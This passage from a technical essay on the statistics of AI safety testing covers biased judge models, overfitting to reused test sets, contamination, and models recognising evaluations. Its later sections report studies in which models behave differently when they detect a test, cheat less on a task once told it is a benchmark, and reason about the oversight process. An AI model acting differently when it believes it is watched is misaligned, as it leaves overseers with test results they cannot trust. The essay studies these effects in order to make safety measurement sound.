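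A judge could realistically shift the measured rate by two percentage points. Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, judge the same 35,005 replies. They gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies, but Llama found full compliance in 5.6% and Claude in 8.3%. The standard error from sampling would be about 0.15 points if the replies were independent. The disagreements were mostly in one direction. Claude saw partial or full compliance in 2,520 replies that Llama had labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only 203 times.

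Larsen also found that Claude, used as the judge, gave different labels to identical replies in 0.44% of pairs for one tested model and 3.6% for another. Repeating the judgements can reduce this noise, but not the bias from a judge that consistently applies the rubric too strictly or too leniently.

Judges on a panel may also make the same mistakes. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, a majority vote of three safety classifiers flagged 312 cases, but human reviewers rejected most of them. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the request's harmful intent, so compliance was no longer a failure. In another 135, the intent had survived or was unclear, but the reviewers found that the model had not really complied in 94 of them. The reruns were therefore consistent partly because the classifiers were. A harmless exchange flagged five times in a row looks like a stable result but is still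 an error, and the correlation of 0.78 reflects the consistency of both the model and the classifiers.

In the *Thomson* suite, GLM-5.2 wrote most of the base prompts, judged all the replies and was one of the five models tested. The report acknowledges this overlap and says nobody calibrated the labels against human judgements. The margins of 0.46 to 0.92 points given earlier therefore cover only the choice of prompts and the randomness of the replies.

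To correct for errors that a judge's labels share, evaluators need labels from a better source, such as people, on a random sample of the replies, including those that the judge passed. They can then add the average difference on that sample (human label minus automatic label) to the automatic rate on the full test, the same correction that AIPW makes for a predictor. The precision of this correction depends on the number of human labels. If people and the judge disagree on 5% of replies, 500 human labels leave a standard error of about 1 percentage point, whether the judge labels 10,000 replies or a million. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 50,000 human labels, or 10,000 if the disagreement rate were 1%.

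## Models that are tuned to the items or recognise them

Test items influence a model when its developer revises it after each score, or when the items get into its training data. Human labels can correct a judge's errors, but they can't fix this problem. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if it has never seen the items.

### Revising the model after each score

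A developer may test an assistant, change it and test the new version on the same items. If every version belongs to a class that the developer fixed beforehand, such as all thresholds of one filter, the uniform bound for that class still applies. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that such a bound covers the whole class at once, so it doesn't matter whether earlier results guided the choice of version. But a developer who can add training data, rewrite the system prompt or replace the base model can seldom name a small class in advance.

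Dwork and colleagues therefore count the possible reports instead of the models. Take the developer's way of responding to results as given. The second version depends on one pass/fail report, so there are only two versions it could be. There are four possible third versions, and after 20 reports there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible final versions. The items determine which of these the developer builds, but they don't affect the list itself. The union bound over the list therefore applies, even though nobody could write the list down. If the developer has received b bits of feedback, the two-sided Hoeffding margin is

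ε = √( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 20 pass/fail reports on 1,000 items, the error bound grows from 4.3 to 9.4 percentage points. If the developer makes some decisions at random, the same argument applies to each outcome of the random choices.

This *description-length bound* depends on all the information about the test that reaches the developer. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the feedback gets more detailed.

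| Feedback before the final version | Margin (points) | Exact upper limit if the final version has no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 0.30% |
| 20 pass/fail reports | 9.4 | 1.7% |
| 20 failure counts | 27 | 13% |
| One report with the result on every item | 59 | 50% |

A developer can tune a filter to the test items even when the test reports only pass or fail. Suppose the test measures how well filters tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer builds 20 filters, each of which labels every possible prompt by a coin toss, and learns whether each got at least half of the 1,000 test prompts right. The developer reverses the labels of any filter that didn't, then combines all 20 by majority vote. The combined filter gets about 54% of the test prompts right on average, but only 50% of new ones. The gap between its accuracy on test prompts and on new ones exceeds the usual margin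 of 4.3 points about half the time.

Dwork and colleagues produced a larger effect with an ordinary workflow. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout (test) examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

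### Limiting what the test reveals

The *reusable holdout* is a way to answer many questions about a test set while revealing little about it. In *Thresholdout*, the version that Dwork and colleagues analyse in most detail, the developer computes a score on a separate training set, and the algorithm compares it with the score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

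The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison. This makes its answers *differentially private*, meaning that replacing one item barely changes the probability of any answer. The developer therefore can't learn enough about individual items to tune a model to them. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within τ of the true average as long as the number of models whose training scores are off by more than τ/2 stays below the budget.

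The number of items this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but the constants are large. For 20 questions, a budget of two and a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, the proof requires about 2.3 million items. After 20 pass/fail reports, the description-length bound requires fewer than 900 for the same margin. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting.

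Their second algorithm, *SparseValidate*, answers yes/no questions and limits the number of alarms. If the developer asks 100 questions and at most three answers are alarms, there are only 166,751 possible transcripts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The margin for the next model on 1,000 items is then 8.9 points instead of 19.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use the same counting idea for competitions, in which participants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder announces a new score only if it improves on the best so far by more than a step η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. There can be only about 1/η improvements, so a short list of when they happened and how large they were describes everything the participant has learned. With k submissions and a suitable step, the error in the best score is at most of order

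( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(ln k/n). For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, their counting argument gives a margin of about 16 points at 95% confidence. If participants saw exact scores, the description-length bound would give a margin of 68 points. The guarantee covers only the best result so far. That is enough for a developer who releases the best version, but a 16-point margin is far too wide for a claim about rare failures.

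The Ladder also assumes that participants don't pool what they learn from separate accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the required number of items grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Several teams at one company could create the same problem. Safety suites often report a separate score for each kind of harm, and tests with several scores are even harder to protect. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that if the leaderboard must track the best model under every possible weighting of the criteria, the required number of items can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

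### How much overfitting reuse has caused

Reusing test sets seems to have caused less overfitting in practice than these bounds allow. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a study by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for heavily reused image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, so adaptive overfitting was probably not the main reason for the drop. Blum and Hardt likewise found little overfitting in the submissions to a Kaggle competition.

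One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so testing another version adds little chance of a lucky result. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) takes this explanation from earlier work.

The feedback may also have influenced fewer decisions than there were test runs. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed measuring overfitting by the amount of information needed to describe the final model to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that leaked from the test. If the developer used test results to make only three choices, each among eight options listed beforehand, the description takes 9 bits. The margin for 1,000 items is then 7.0 points, however many rounds the developer ran.

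This evidence is mostly about accuracy, and even an error of half a percentage point would be larger than the 0.30% limit in the running example. Developers who deliberately exploit the feedback can also do much more damage than those who don't. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* reports simple attacks on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks and concludes that responding mainly to clear improvements may protect a benchmark less than people expected.

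### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* occurs when test items, or close copies of them, enter the training data. If the copies come with safe replies, the model may learn to refuse harmful requests in general or only these, and it passes the test either way.

The limit of 0.30% assumes that a riskier model would probably fail at least one of the 1,000 items. A model that has memorised the items passes regardless of its risk, so passing every item gives no upper limit on risk below 100%. The description-length bound doesn't help, because training has exposed the model to the items in full, and uniform bounds for large networks exceed 100%.

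A test still provides some evidence if only part of it has leaked. If evaluators know which items leaked, they can drop them. If they know only that at most 500 of the 1,000 did, a test with no failures still gives a limit of 0.60%, because the model must have passed at least 500 items it had never seen. With ten failures, they have to assume that all ten were among the unseen items, and the limit is 3.4%. Both limits hold only if the leak is unrelated to the model's failures. People share prompts online because those prompts make models fail, so the leaked items may well be the hardest.

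Fresh items solve this problem. If evaluators draw 300 items from P after training has ended, and the model passes them all, the limit is 1.0% regardless of what it has memorised. Dwork and colleagues note that, before the reusable holdout, collecting a fresh set was the only known safe approach when earlier results had influenced a model. Evaluators who want to reuse the items must also keep them private. Sending them to a model on the developer's servers may expose them, and every published score gives the developer some feedback.

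A model may still recognise a private test. Williams and colleagues included two of OpenAI's private benchmarks in a study of whether GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. In separate calls, the model classified complete transcripts as tests or real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every category of traditional test, including the private ones, and misclassified 5.38% of production conversations as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

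### Why weights can't correct for recognition

Suppose a model fails on item x with probability r_test(x) in a test and r_use(x) in real use. Importance weights turn an average over Q into an average over P, but the losses still come from the test:

E_Q[wℓ] = Σ P(x)·r_test(x)

The risk is the same sum with r_use in place of r_test. The weighted estimate is therefore off, on average, by

R − E_Q[wℓ] = Σ P(x)·( r_use(x) − r_test(x) )

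The error does not depend on n or Q, so it remains even with perfect weights, unlimited items or items drawn directly from P. If a model fails on 1% of requests in use but avoids 90% of those failures in a test, its measured failure rate is 0.1%.

One could try to fix the method by counting every cue the model receives as part of the item. The same input then has the same failure probability everywhere, but the test contains almost nothing that looks like real use. In Williams and colleagues' figures, the detector labels about 95% of production conversations as real, compared with at most 1.1% of test items. If behaviour depended only on this label, the few test items labelled real would each need a weight of 86, and 1,000 items would have an effective sample size of about 12. Tests that the detector recognised every time have no items labelled real, so no valid weights would exist for them.

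### Recognising a test and saying so

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted, and may not behave differently in either case. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured only whether models could recognise tests when asked. They gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, with questions such as whether the interaction served a real need. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

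Which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in these scores, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues think direct questions give an upper bound on recognition if the models answer honestly, but nobody has tested whether they do.

Open-weight models are worse at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 such models beat chance and that the best scored 0.714. The ability to detect tests, behaviour in tests and the ease of controlling that behaviour were only weakly related, with one of 15 correlations significant. A low detection score therefore doesn't show that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

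Some models' reasoning includes statements that they may be in a test. Williams and colleagues found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's samples from their alignment tests and in 0.018% of its production conversations. They also found *metagaming*, which is reasoning about the oversight process, in 62% to 76% of the alignment-test samples and 0.12% of the production conversations.

Developers can compare such rates to find unrealistic tests. On most of the safety tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with the exception of the jailbreak test, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often as in normal deployment. But a low rate can't show that a model is unaware of being tested, as the report cautions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using each model's internal activations,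 with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models studied.

### Measured changes in behaviour

To estimate the error in the formula above, researchers have to compare how models behave in tests and in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this for six OpenAI models in a study published on 3 November 2026 and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They tested whether the models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs of the coding tool Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

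The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the input. These guesses were not randomly assigned, so the harder cases may also have been the more misleading ones. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

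The results contradict the common assumption that models behave better when they notice a test. Nayan and colleagues, for example, describe compliance in tests as an optimistic upper bound on compliance in use, but for the Codex models the test would have exaggerated the risk. Evaluators who know only that a model recognises a test therefore can't tell whether to correct the result up or down.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models, using a task that tempts them to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The added line probably caused the drop, because the prompts were otherwise the same. The result comes from a single task, chosen because it had previously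 shown the most telling change, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.1's small change is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the line or may already have recognised the test without it.

The same ambiguity affects experiments that tell models they are in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given this message still assigned a probability of 15% to 55% to the answer that they were in an evaluation. Comparing two prompts can therefore miss much of the difference between a test and real use. This is a reason for caution about the reassuring results that *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises. One study found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and another found that stated awareness had little effect on behaviour.

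Developers often report how frequently a model recognises tests, but not how much this changes its behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, interpretability tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no information on how large these effects were or whether they made the model look safer. Evaluators can't use the 43% figure to correct a failure rate without that information.

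### Items from real use

The most direct remedy is to make the test resemble deployment. Williams and colleagues ran simulations that reuse past user conversations. All three measures of awareness in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in production, whereas traditional tests differed from production by factors of up to 1,489.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only 11.6% of the time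 when the imitating model lacked these resources. According to Infobae, OpenAI still warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even if the conversation is real. Test designs may also need replacing, since newer models can recognise test environments that older models did not.

Even when the prompts are realistic, a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its actual misbehaviour rates. This measures the difference between r_use and r_test almost directly, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same. These differences accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors, including the factor of 21 for calculator hacking. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences can arise even if the model doesn't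 recognise the test.

Evaluators could add the measured difference to the test's upper limit. If a test gives a limit of 0.30% and the risk in use is at most 4 percentage points higher than in the test, the risk in use is at most 4.3%. But measuring the difference precisely enough for a claim about rare failures takes thousands of judged conversations from real use. With a random sample of that size, evaluators can apply the exact binomial bound to the deployed model and don't need the test.

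A comparison after release is therefore most useful for judging how far to trust the same test for the next model, but only if the difference it finds stays about the same from one model to the next. In peralice's experiment, the extra line changed the cheating rate by 4 points for Fable 5.1 but 27 points for its successor.
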